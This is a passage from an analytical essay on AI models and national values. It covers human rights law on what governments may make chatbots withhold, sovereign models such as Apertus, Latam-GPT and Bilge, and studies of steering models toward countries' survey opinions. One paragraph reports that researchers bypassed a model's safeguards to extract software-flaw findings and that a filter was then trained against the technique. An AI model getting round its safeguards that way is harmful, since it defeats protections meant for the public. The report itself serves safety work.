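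Whether a restriction is proportionate depends on how much the model has to refuse. UN experts distinguish incitement from merely hateful speech by looking at the context, the speaker's standing and intent, the content, the size of the audience and the likelihood of harm. To judge likelihood, the UN's human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) looks for a reasonable probability that the speech would succeed in inciting action against the targeted group.

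A chatbot has the content of the requested message but little information about most of these factors. It usually can't determine whether the user is a student or a militia leader, or how many people will see the message. Refusing to write the message is reasonable under such uncertainty, because an innocent user loses little. It would be unreasonable to refuse a historian who asks how Rwandan radio incited killings in 1994, and a law that required both refusals would be disproportionate. Nor is a law justified just because its title includes the word "incitement". OHCHR notes that people who really incite violence go unpunished while authorities use vague laws to persecute minorities.

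Article 20 does not mention sexual orientation, so it does not oblige a state to ban calls to attack gay people. A state may still ban such calls under Article 19 to protect gay people's rights.

### A demand to withhold information on gay rights

A ban on "promoting" homosexuality is probably too vague to meet the condition of legality. But a government could fix this by listing exactly what a chatbot must leave out, so the case against the ban also needs an argument that doesn't depend on vagueness.

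Governments usually justify such restrictions as protecting public morals. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts this aim only if the principles behind the restriction do not derive "exclusively from a single tradition" and the restriction does not discriminate. The Ugandan law might meet the first condition, since Christian and Muslim leaders both supported it, but the second is harder to meet. In *Toonen v Australia* (1994), the Committee found that Tasmania's ban on sex between men violated the Covenant, and it read the Covenant's protection against sex discrimination as covering sexual orientation.

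In 2012 the Committee applied this to speech in the case of Irina Fedotova, whom a Russian court had fined for displaying posters near a school. One of them said "Homosexuality is normal". Russia argued that it was protecting children, but the Committee found that it had given no reasonable and objective grounds for treating homosexuality differently from sexuality in general. A government that cannot justify punishing posters that children may see can hardly justify withholding an AI model's private answer from an adult.

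The demand also fails the necessity test. An accurate account of the law poses no obvious direct threat, and a government worried about children could instead restrict sexually explicit material, whether gay or straight. The UN Human Rights Committee also lists discussion of human rights as protected expression. It says that people should receive information about their rights under the Covenant, which is what someone is asking for when they ask what rights gay people have.

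Governments that object to this conclusion have an argument. In 1982 the Committee reasoned that public morals differed widely and that no common standard existed, so it found no violation when Finland's state-controlled broadcaster censored programmes about homosexuality. Egypt ratified the Covenant that year, and its government can fairly say that it accepted a text that does not mention sexual orientation and that the Committee changed its interpretation afterwards.

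### A demand to refuse criticism of a head of state

A demand that chatbots refuse to criticize the president is disproportionate, even though it can meet the conditions of legality and legitimate aim, since a law against insulting him may be clear and he has a reputation to protect. The UN Human Rights Committee regards heads of state as "legitimately subject to criticism and political opposition" and says that an insult alone does not justify a penalty. In 2005 it found that Angola had violated the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights by convicting the journalist Rafael Marques, who had accused the president of promoting corruption.

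Under international human rights law, a government may protect a president from false accusations as it protects any other citizen, so a national law could forbid a model to invent a story in which he takes a bribe. The law would still have to let the model summarize the opposition's case against him and report what journalists have found.

### The case for applying the test to companies and models

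In *Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2018), David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called on social media companies to adopt human rights law as the standard for their own rules. He argues that national laws cannot supply common rules for users in many countries, and that the companies' own rules are too vague and changeable to do so. Human rights law already exists, and governments helped to write it.

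Human rights law also gives a company a better answer to a government. A company that refuses to remove criticism of a president can point to a treaty that the president's own country has probably ratified, instead of relying on its terms of service. Kaye makes this conditional on companies consistently applying the same standards to their own restrictions. A company that removes lawful speech for commercial reasons will struggle to argue credibly that a government's restrictions aren't necessary.

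Douek writes in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* (2019) that this idea was fairly far from the mainstream before Kaye's report, but that this had changed within about a year. In *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online* (2018), Evelyn Aswad, a law professor who had worked at the US State Department, applied the idea to Twitter's hate speech rules. She concluded that companies could and should align their rules with Article 19, though more discussion was needed about how to turn a law for states into rules for companies. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, has since applied the three-part test to individual cases.

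Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues extend the argument to AI in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They argue that AI researchers often assume a consensus on values that does not exist, and they propose human rights as an explicit set of values that people in many cultures already recognize.

Anthropic seems to have moved away from this approach, at least in its wording. Its 2023 principles for Claude referred to the Universal Declaration. Mor, Abend and colleagues write in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the January 2026 constitution does not contain the term "human rights". They argue that human rights law would have given the document an internationally legitimate foundation and a common language for the many countries where people use Claude. They would also add serious human rights harms to the short list of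 things Claude must never do.

But Mor and colleagues acknowledge that the constitution already lists privacy, education and political freedom among the values Claude should weigh. Adding the term would make little difference if Claude went on weighing them as before. It would matter more if Anthropic told Claude to use the three-part test when a government wants something withheld, because outsiders could then check the answers against the Committee's decisions. OpenAI called human rights paramount in its 2025 red lines but cited no treaty there, so outsiders can't use that wording to check answers in the same way.

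### A law written for governments

Article 19 is hard to apply to companies. A government needs a good reason to silence somebody, but a newspaper may turn down a column simply because it prefers another. The legitimate aims for restricting speech, such as protecting national security or public morals, are also a government's concerns. A cooking app that declines to discuss elections serves none of these aims, so Article 19, read literally, would mean that the app violates its users' rights.

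Kaye allows companies to take the size, structure and function of their services into account. This would excuse the cooking app but not a general-purpose assistant, which people use to find out about anything. The objection is also weak when a government is responsible for an omission, because the government then has to justify it. It is stronger when a company omits something on its own initiative, and in such cases the test is probably better as a guide than as a rule.

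Restrictions are also harder to identify in chatbots than on social media. Removing a post is plainly a restriction, but every answer a model writes leaves out nearly everything it could have included. A developer could decide which omissions count as restrictions by comparing countries. If the model names support groups in Amsterdam, for example, leaving out a similar group in Kampala would count as a restriction.

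### Whether the law is too general

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argues in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) that human rights law leaves many hard cases undecided. She warns that companies can use its language to make their own choices look principled.

A 2021 Oversight Board decision illustrates her point. A Dutch user had posted a video of a child meeting adults who wore blackface to play Zwarte Piet, a figure in the country's St Nicholas celebrations. Most of the Board upheld Facebook's removal of the video because they thought such images contributed to harm against Black people. A minority thought the evidence of harm was too weak to justify the removal. Both sides applied the same standards, and those standards would not clearly settle whether a model should draw Zwarte Piet when asked.

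It is also unclear whether the German ban on Holocaust denial is compatible with international human rights law. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson for denying that the Nazis had used gas chambers to kill Jews, because his statements could strengthen antisemitism. In 2011, however, the Committee said that the Covenant does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions about history. German law punishes denial only if it occurs publicly or at a meeting, and in a way that could disturb the peace. That makes the ban easier to defend than a general one, and much easier than the Ugandan law. A model can state the truth about the Holocaust without knowing whether the ban is compatible, but it might need to know if a user asks it to write a denialist pamphlet.

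These disagreements are a good reason not to use human rights law to decide every output, but a weaker objection to using it as a minimum standard, which can be limited to clear cases. For example, experts who disagree about Zwarte Piet can still agree that a government may not prohibit a chatbot from mentioning the opposition's criticisms of the president.

### Countries that reject parts of it

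A state can join a treaty with a reservation, which limits the provisions it accepts. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, joined the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects. It therefore rejects part of the duty to prohibit incitement. Kaye counted 170 states that had ratified the Covenant by 2018, but Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Malaysia have not joined it, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

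Under the Guiding Principles, companies have the same responsibilities whether or not the local government has joined the relevant treaty. That answers the legal objection, but an Emirati official could still make the political complaint that an American company is applying a treaty his country never accepted. OpenAI could reply that it at least didn't write the treaty itself, unlike the rest of its rules.

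Regional courts and UN bodies can also reach different results. The European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities some discretion, called a "margin of appreciation", especially on questions of morals. In 1976 it upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, although the book circulated freely in other European countries. The UN Human Rights Committee refuses to judge free expression by such a margin. A developer would have to decide which body to follow where they differ. They don't differ much on gay rights, and in 2017 the European court also ruled against Russia's laws on gay propaganda.

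The broadest objection is that these rights are not universal. When the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration, no state voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia and the Soviet Union. Uganda had no vote because it was still under British rule. In 1993 Asian governments meeting in Bangkok called human rights universal, but added that countries should consider them in light of their own histories, cultures and religions.

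Supporters can point out that diplomats from Lebanon and China helped to draft the Declaration, and that Uganda chose to join the Covenant in 1995. A company that applies Article 19 in Uganda is holding the government to its own promise. Most Ugandans probably still disagree with the Committee about homosexuality. But these rights exist largely to protect people from majorities, and they would do little for a lesbian in Kampala if they depended on her neighbours' approval.

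### What the floor leaves open

A minimum based on the clear cases would contain few rules. A model would not be allowed to withhold what the law says about gay people, how the police enforce it or where to find legal help, or to refuse to report criticism of a government. It would also not be allowed to help anyone incite violence against a minority or track down people to persecute.

Beyond that, a Jordanian version could be more formal than an Andorran one and could mention that most Jordanians disapprove of homosexuality. It would not have to argue for same-sex marriage. In *Joslin v New Zealand* (2002), the Committee held that the Covenant does not require states to allow it.

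The minimum has even less bearing on the case of the ageing mother. The Covenant does not settle whether adult children must look after their parents, so a model could start with family care in Egypt and professional help in the Netherlands. The minimum might still limit how the model describes family care in Egypt. Under the UN's 1979 convention on discrimination against women, states should change customs that rest on stereotyped roles for men and women, and under the Guiding Principles, companies should consider UN standards on women's rights where they may affect women. The model could assume that the family will care for the mother, but not that the daughter will do the work while her brothers pay.

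A government that runs its own chatbot is in a different legal position from OpenAI, because the Covenant binds every branch of the state and sometimes semi-state bodies. If a ministry in a country that has joined the Covenant trained a model to withhold information about the law on gay rights, the state would be breaking the treaty.

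## The case for national models

A national model, often called a sovereign model, is one that a country's own institutions build or control. Under the other options, a foreign company usually keeps control of the model. A ministry can ask OpenAI for a local version and a court can order OpenAI to leave something out, but neither can change what the model learned in training or keep it running if the company withdraws it.

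An opinion column in Daily Sabah (2026), a pro-government Turkish newspaper, makes the broadest case for building a national model. The columnist calls dependence on foreign models "epistemic dependency" and considers it worse than dependence on foreign gas because it is largely invisible. A country that imports gas can map the pipelines and look for another supplier. Foreign developers decide which sources a model relies on, which questions it won't answer and which way of framing an issue seems normal. When a daughter in Ankara asks a model how to care for her ageing mother, she sees the answer but none of those decisions.

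The columnist also argues that the most serious harm happens in training, because every search tool, classroom app and newsroom that relies on the model then repeats its errors. This is a good argument against settling for a country-specific default. A developer can use a system prompt to tell ChatGPT to assume that Turkish families look after their parents at home, but can't use it to add the Turkish sources missing from the model's training data. Web search can fill such gaps, but only if somebody notices them.

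### The June 2026 cut-off

The other motive is fear of losing access, which grew after the US order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came on June 12, 2026, three days after the models' release, and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

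The two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was for a small group of trusted organizations that use it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new filter against the technique. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, as Sobhan also reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

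The cut-off did limited practical damage because it lasted less than three weeks and Anthropic's older models kept working. Someone in Seoul who used Claude for advice about her mother could have switched to an older version. Americans lost Fable 5 too, but the dispute was between an American company and its own government, and other countries had no say in it.

South Korea had more at stake than most countries. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미 앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 한국 ‘글래스윙 참여’도 제동* reports that the country's internet security agency, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom had just gained access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, although Korean companies had not yet begun using it in earnest.

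On July 16, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training existing Korean models on security data. He admitted that Korean models were not yet good enough for the threats the country faced, and he wanted the country to consider building a model on a par with Mythos in the long run (*Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year*, The Korea Times, 2026). Analysts cited in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) see persistent gaps in software, computing capacity and experience of large-scale training.

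The cut-off strengthened an existing South Korean policy. The government had started a competition in 2025 to find national AI champions, and Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI* lists four companies still in it in June 2026: LG AI Research, Motif Technologies, SK Telecom and Upstage. At the end of August, Ha Jung-woo, a new senior official on the president's AI council, warned that export controls could return at any time. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he also wanted a review of whether the national model project still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with frontier models.

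The Korean plan has little to do with values, since a model can find software flaws without reflecting Korean views of the family. A country that worries only about losing access to foreign models can reduce that risk without relying entirely on its own model. The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) recommends domestic models for defence and government, but also systems that can switch between models from several companies and countries.

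### Three ways to build one

A country can train a model from scratch, train an open model further, or rent a customized version of a frontier model. A rented model is a national model only in a loose sense, because the country controls so little of it.

| Way of building | Weights | Behaviour rules | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, like Switzerland's Apertus | The country's developers own them and can publish them | The country's developers write them | The developers can repeat or change any stage of training |
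| Further training of an open model, like Latam-GPT | The local developers hold their own copy, under the original company's licence | The local developers write them, but the model has already learned habits from its first training | The local developers can retrain their copy, but a foreign company decides whether to release a better base |
| Renting a customized frontier model, like Estonia's school app | The foreign company keeps them | The customer sets them within the company's limits | The company decides, and can withdraw the model |

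Protection against a cut-off depends mainly on whether the country has a copy of the weights. A ministry that had downloaded an open model in May 2026 could have run it on its own computers throughout June, whatever the US government ordered. A ministry that rents access from an American company has only a contract, which doesn't override an American export control.

Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, shows that a country can further train existing models without depending on one supplier. The national programme AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch, then built later ones on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. If one of those companies stopped releasing its weights, AI Singapore could continue with another's.

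Some projects don't fit the table. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Who controls such a model depends on whether the contract gives the customer the weights and the means to retrain them.

### Apertus and the Swiss AI Charter

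Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, both trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. About 40% of that text is in languages other than English. The developers also published the code, the weights and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can examine every stage.

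They are equally open about how Apertus should behave. Their Swiss AI Charter has eleven articles, which draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Several clauses are relevant to the question about gay rights. The model should not treat one region's rules as universal, and it should distinguish between defending fundamental rights and taking a partisan position. None of the articles mentions a duty to care for parents, so the charter offers only general advice on the mother's question, such as respecting people's choices and recognizing that cultures differ.

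Most of the charter would suit almost any country, but one clause has a more recognizable slant. Under it, the model should encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Swiss women couldn't vote in federal elections until 1971, and many of them would probably have preferred a sudden change to such a long wait. A model that followed this clause closely might advise people campaigning against a ban on gay sex to be patient.

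To test support for the charter, Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents. An average of 97.3% agreed with each article, excluding neutral answers. But respondents judged whole articles, each with several clauses, so the survey doesn't show how many of them agreed with the advice about careful steps. It also didn't include people in other countries, and accuracy and preventing harm would presumably be popular in Egypt too. The high agreement therefore shows that Swiss residents accept the charter, but not that its values are especially Swiss.

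The developers used another model to apply the charter in training. For contested questions, they gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the full charter and had it score possible answers from 1 to 9. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs. Further training made Apertus more likely to give answers that ranked highly. To check the scoring, the developers had Qwen make a good answer progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This test shows that Qwen can detect a bad answer, but not that it applies the charter as a Swiss person would.

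Hernández-Cano and colleagues also wrote SwitzerlandQA, a five-language test of knowledge about Switzerland. The smaller Apertus model scored 62.1% and the larger one 60.2%. A model can correctly describe how Swiss cantons work without giving answers that favour federalism, so a test like this can't measure whether its values are Swiss.

### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT with the support of 65 institutions from 15 countries, and launched the model on February 10, 2026. Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026) describes the aim as countering the biases of an industry centred on the United States. The developers have drawn on local texts, which include court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and Colombian school textbooks, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*.

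Latam-GPT is less independent than its launch suggested. Levy Daniel (2026) points out in *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* that CENIA started from Meta's Llama and used Amazon's computing infrastructure, and that the project's representatives barely mentioned either at the launch. To collect training data, the team also made a public chatbot, Copuchat, using OpenAI's models, the kind of foreign models that Latam-GPT is meant to offer an alternative to.

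CENIA's stated goals concern language, history and culture more than conduct. A copy of CENIA's model card lists better conversation, usefulness and performance on regional tasks among the aims of fine-tuning. None of these is a rule for contested questions, and the project does not seem to have published anything like the Swiss charter. Such rules would matter most when developers train a model to prefer some answers over others, a stage included in the slides *LatamGPT* (Florez, 2026). But the model on LatamGPT's release page is called "Llama-3.1-70B-LatamGPT-SFT-1.0". "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, so the released version may not have gone through the later stage.

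A regional charter would also be hard to write. Argentina has let same-sex couples marry since 2010, while Paraguay's constitution limits marriage to a man and a woman. CENIA can teach the model both laws, but a single Latin American view of same-sex marriage would misrepresent one country or the other.

Tests of Latin American models have mostly measured knowledge. In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 23,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles about 20 Latin American countries. One is about the day of the month when people in Argentina traditionally eat ñoquis (the 29th). PatagonIA, a model specialized in Chilean Spanish, answered 82.0% of the Spanish-language questions about Latin America correctly. GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same (81.5%), and the French model Mistral-medium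 scored higher (83.9%). Every model did better on questions about Spain (PatagonIA scored 86.9%), though those questions may have been easier. Karmim and colleagues had not yet reported results for Latam-GPT, but noted that they would follow.

A better comparison for Latam-GPT is with the model it came from. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*, a blog post by vgaraujov, compares it with Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 70B and two newer, smaller models, and suggests that the extra training improved its knowledge of Latin America. A researcher could test values the same way, by putting the World Values Survey's questions and dilemmas like the mother's to both versions of Llama and checking whether Latam-GPT's answers are closer than Meta's to those of Chileans or Peruvians. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Latam-GPT, Apertus or Bilge, so the claim that national models have national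 values remains unproven.

### Bilge

Turkey's Bilge is backed by the most ambitious argument and the least public evidence. TÜBİTAK BİLGEM, a state research centre, developed it under the Ministry of Industry and Technology, and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan announced it when he presented the country's AI plan. According to the column in Daily Sabah, versions with 1.9 billion and 27 billion weights exist, and one with 122 billion is in development.

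The columnist believes that a model trained on a nation's own texts also absorbs its values, memory and feelings. Training text influences a model, but Turkish texts include Islamist sermons, feminist novels and decades of argument between secular and religious newspapers. Which Turkish values Bilge expresses would depend on how its developers select from these texts and what they reward in post-training. The column describes no rules for either. It reports that Bilge came first in translation, which is a test of language skill. It also notes that Bilge is not yet open to the public, so outsiders can't ask it the question about the mother and compare its answer with ChatGPT's.

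The column also cites Bulgaria's BgGPT and the Ukrainian model MamayLM as evidence that governments agree with its diagnosis that "whoever outsources the model outsources the meaning". But the developers built both on Google's open Gemma models. Either the slogan is wrong, or these projects outsource the meaning too.

### Whether a foreign base brings foreign values

Latam-GPT's further training used about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion, so the Latin American stage added about 2%. If Llama had learned to treat an American care home as the normal solution for an ageing mother, 2% more text might not change that, especially if little of it was about families.

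Supporters can reply that post-training often has more influence than its size suggests. It uses far less text than the first stage of training, yet it turns a program that only continues text into an assistant that refuses some requests. A country could therefore take a foreign base model and still teach it different habits. This works in principle, but the country has to write down which habits it wants and check that the model learned them.

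Training from scratch avoids a foreign base model but not all foreign influence. More than half of Apertus's training text was in English. Its developers used a Chinese model to judge its answers to contested questions and a scoring model built on Llama for other topics. They still have an advantage over CENIA because they chose these data and models themselves and could replace any of them.

### Whether people would use it

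Levy Daniel expects most people to choose the dominant models if Latam-GPT can't match them, which would leave Latin America a consumer of foreign AI. Evidence from Estonia suggests that she is right. Students there prefer ordinary ChatGPT to their school app, even though the app runs on the same company's technology.

Low adoption is a serious problem for the argument from epistemic dependency, because a national model can't change how a society gets its information if hardly anyone uses it. The argument from access is less affected, because a reserve model for hospitals and ministries only has to be good enough for the work, even if it isn't popular.

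Pak-Sun Ting, whose company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model in Hong Kong, told Gordon that governments don't need the most powerful models. He sells to governments, but his claim is plausible. A model that understands Cantonese well could help a hospital or a police station even if it is poor at advanced mathematics. Governments can also reach people by putting a national model into services they already use. South Korea has sought bids for a free chatbot for all residents, according to a report from The Register republished by SoylentNews (2026).

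A country might reach more people by improving the models they already use. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) argues that the most successful countries choose which parts of AI to build themselves and rely on trusted partners for the rest. Levy Daniel considers Latam-GPT's curated collection of texts and its collaborative structure its two crucial features. If CENIA published those texts, OpenAI and Google could train on them, and a daughter in Lima might get a better answer about her mother from ChatGPT. The datasets were not yet available when Levy Daniel wrote in May 2026. Publishing them would also leave the companies in charge of how their models use the texts, which supporters of national models want to avoid.

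### When the government controls the model

Bilge's developers could also do everything the Daily Sabah columnist fears from foreign developers. Someone at a state research centre will decide which sources the model relies on and which questions it declines. Turkish media expect its first role in government to include being the president's personal AI assistant, and Turkish law punishes insults to the president. A foreign company can refuse a ministry's request to soften an answer about him, though it risks being fined or blocked, whereas a state engineer who refused would be defying their employer.

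The columnist writes that only a national model can tell a country's true story. But Turks disagree about that story, above all about the Kurds and what happened to the Armenians in 1915. For people whose version the state rejects, a model trained abroad may be more useful than a national one because the state doesn't control it.

National institutions can be independent of the government, as many universities and some public broadcasters are. Swiss universities built Apertus. A consortium from 15 countries built Latam-GPT, and one president couldn't easily control it, though the Chilean government did help pay for the model. Publishing a model and its charter also makes quiet interference harder. Anyone can read and criticize the Swiss charter, and people who dislike its advice about careful steps can train a copy of Apertus without it.

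Keeping the model separate from the state's other work is important even in a democracy. At the July briefing where Bae announced South Korea's cybersecurity model, officials also discussed using AI to detect fake news in real time. If the free chatbot for residents relied on the same system, an official judgment that a story was false could determine what the chatbot told people about it. Koreans could still ask ChatGPT or Claude instead, and they can vote the government out.

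The danger is greatest where a government runs the model, keeps its rules secret and blocks the alternatives. If Turkey did all three, a woman in Istanbul who asked Bilge what rights gay people have there could not easily find out what the answer had left out.

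## Whether models can be steered to a country's values

Country-specific defaults and user settings work only if someone can steer a model's answers in the direction they want. A ministry that orders an Egyptian default for questions about ageing parents, for example, needs to know whether the answers will suit Egyptian families better or just mention Cairo more often. Most researchers who study steerability compare a model's answers with survey responses from people in the country.

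### Measuring closeness to a country

For each survey question, the researcher calculates what share of respondents in the country chose each option, ideally weighting them to match the population, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) does. The model's shares can come from the probabilities it gives each option, from its answers when asked repeatedly, or from asking it to state percentages. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) scores the similarity of the two sets of shares as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between them.

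Suppose 80% of a country says that adult children must care for their parents and 20% says they need not, while the model splits 50/50. The average of the two distributions is 65/35. The next step measures how far each distribution lies from that average, by multiplying each share by the base-2 logarithm of its ratio to the average share and adding up the results:

- Country: 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.35) = 0.078
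- Model: 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.65) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) = 0.068

The mean of these, 0.073, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its square root, 0.27, is the distance, so the similarity is 0.73. Identical distributions score 1 and distributions with no overlap score 0.

A model that always gave the majority's answer would score only 0.67 here, less than the model that in effect tosses a coin. Scoring this way makes sense if the aim is to imitate an opinion poll. But a daughter who asks for advice gets one answer, and the score is a poor measure of whether that answer suits her.

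The measure also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country chose 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that chose 2 and a model that chose 10 would both score 0. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) uses a score based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the model's answers would have to move to match the country's. That score would give the first model 0.89 and the second 0.

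A score that sounds high can still indicate poor alignment. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) applied the Wasserstein score to 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, one of its lowest results. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for different countries cluster near the middle of nearly every scale. Answers in the middle are never very far from anyone's, so it is more informative to ask whether an instruction brings a model closer to a country's values.

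### Cultural prompting

The easiest way to steer a model is cultural prompting, which means telling it to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. Tao, Viberg, Baker and colleagues (2024) popularized the method in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*. They placed GPT models on a map that survey researchers use to compare countries' values, then told the models to answer as an average person from each country. This moved the later models' answers closer to the values of most of the countries.

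Small changes in a prompt's wording considerably affect how closely models match survey responses. Wedgwood and colleagues tried four wordings on 101 survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. When the prompt neither named a country nor used the local language, the models' average distance from the survey responses was between 0.31 and 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each wording reduced that distance. Negative numbers mean the wording increased it.

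| Model | Question in the local language only | User says where she is from | Model answers as if from there | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best results closed only about a fifth of the distance between the models' answers and the country's. The models often changed their answers without getting closer. For example, when GPT-5.4 predicted a local person's answer, its answers moved by 0.261 on average but ended only 0.073 closer to the country's.

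Three of the four models did best when they had to predict what somebody else would say, which is a different task from advising somebody. The case of a daughter who mentions that she is Egyptian belongs in the second column, where the gains are small, as in Pourdavood's test of Claude. GPT-5.4 evidently has information about Egyptians' values that it mostly doesn't apply when an Egyptian asks it something. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. A developer who only wants a model to tell users what their relatives probably expect can be more hopeful than one who wants it to adopt the relatives' view.

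Describing the country at greater length may not help. Dao-Sy and colleagues tested this on Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion weights, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups of people. They measured the distance between the model's choices and those of people in 20 countries. Adding a paragraph that summarized the country's values barely reduced the distance, from 0.454 to 0.452. Having the model answer as six different kinds of people and combining the answers reduced it to 0.364. The study tested one model on one unusual kind of question, so it gives some reason to doubt country descriptions but doesn't show that all prompting fails.

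### Prompting for France

Prompting can also move models towards the wrong country. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), eight models answered a 24-question survey about work and social life, 50 times for each of six countries and 50 times with no country named. Luther and Brown converted the answers into scores on the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions and added up the differences from each country's real scores.

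Across the six countries combined, prompting brought seven of the eight models closer to the right scores. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1, the exception, moved further from the named country's scores in five of the six cases.

Luther and Brown's prompts for France worked badly on nearly all eight models. The models' combined distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489, while their combined distance from the United States fell from 1,028 to 909. All eight ended up nearer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown also conclude that every model shifted closer to the United States, but their own figures contradict this. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 moved away from both countries, though they had started close enough to the United States to remain nearer to it than to France.

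One plausible explanation is that the models gave a generic Western answer. They consistently gave democracies low scores for "power distance", the acceptance of hierarchy, but in Hofstede's data France scores much higher than the United States. A French ministry that added "answer for France" to a system prompt might get a slightly more American assistant without noticing, because the answers would still be in good French.

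### Large and small contrasts

The French result fits a wider pattern in which models handle big differences between countries better than small ones. When predicting local answers, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen all improved most for Jordan. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen got worse for both.

This is partly because a model that starts close to British opinion has little room to improve. But that can't explain Qwen's results for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, where only about a quarter of its answers improved and about 40% got worse.

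The effect of steering also varied by topic. All four models improved most clearly on religion, with large gains on questions such as how important God is in a person's life. They did much worse on trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than Indian respondents expressed, and it did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents reported.

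A developer can therefore expect a model to distinguish Egyptian values from Dutch ones on religion and perhaps on family duty. The developer has much less reason to expect it to distinguish between similar countries, such as Egypt and Jordan or the Netherlands and Germany, and a system with a separate default for every country would have to do that constantly.

### Answering in the local language

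If the language of a prompt affects the values a model expresses, users who write in their own language already steer the model a little. Liu and colleagues tested this with eight models and ten countries. They translated the instructions, examples and survey questions, and had the models give a percentage for each answer option. Using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese. Telling the models in English to pretend to be Chinese had almost the same effect (0.836), and doing both raised the score to 0.859. The German results were similar.

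These findings conflict with those of Wedgwood and colleagues, who found that the local language alone slightly worsened the match for three of their four models. Liu and colleagues report that Durmus and colleagues also found no improvement from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Differences in how the models had to answer may explain some of the conflict. A change of language can shift a model's percentages from 60/40 to 55/45 without changing which option it picks, and researchers would detect that only if they asked the model for percentages. The two recent studies also used different models and countries.

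Neither result helps much with national defaults, because any effect of Arabic would be the same for users in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco.

### Adjusting outputs as the model generates them

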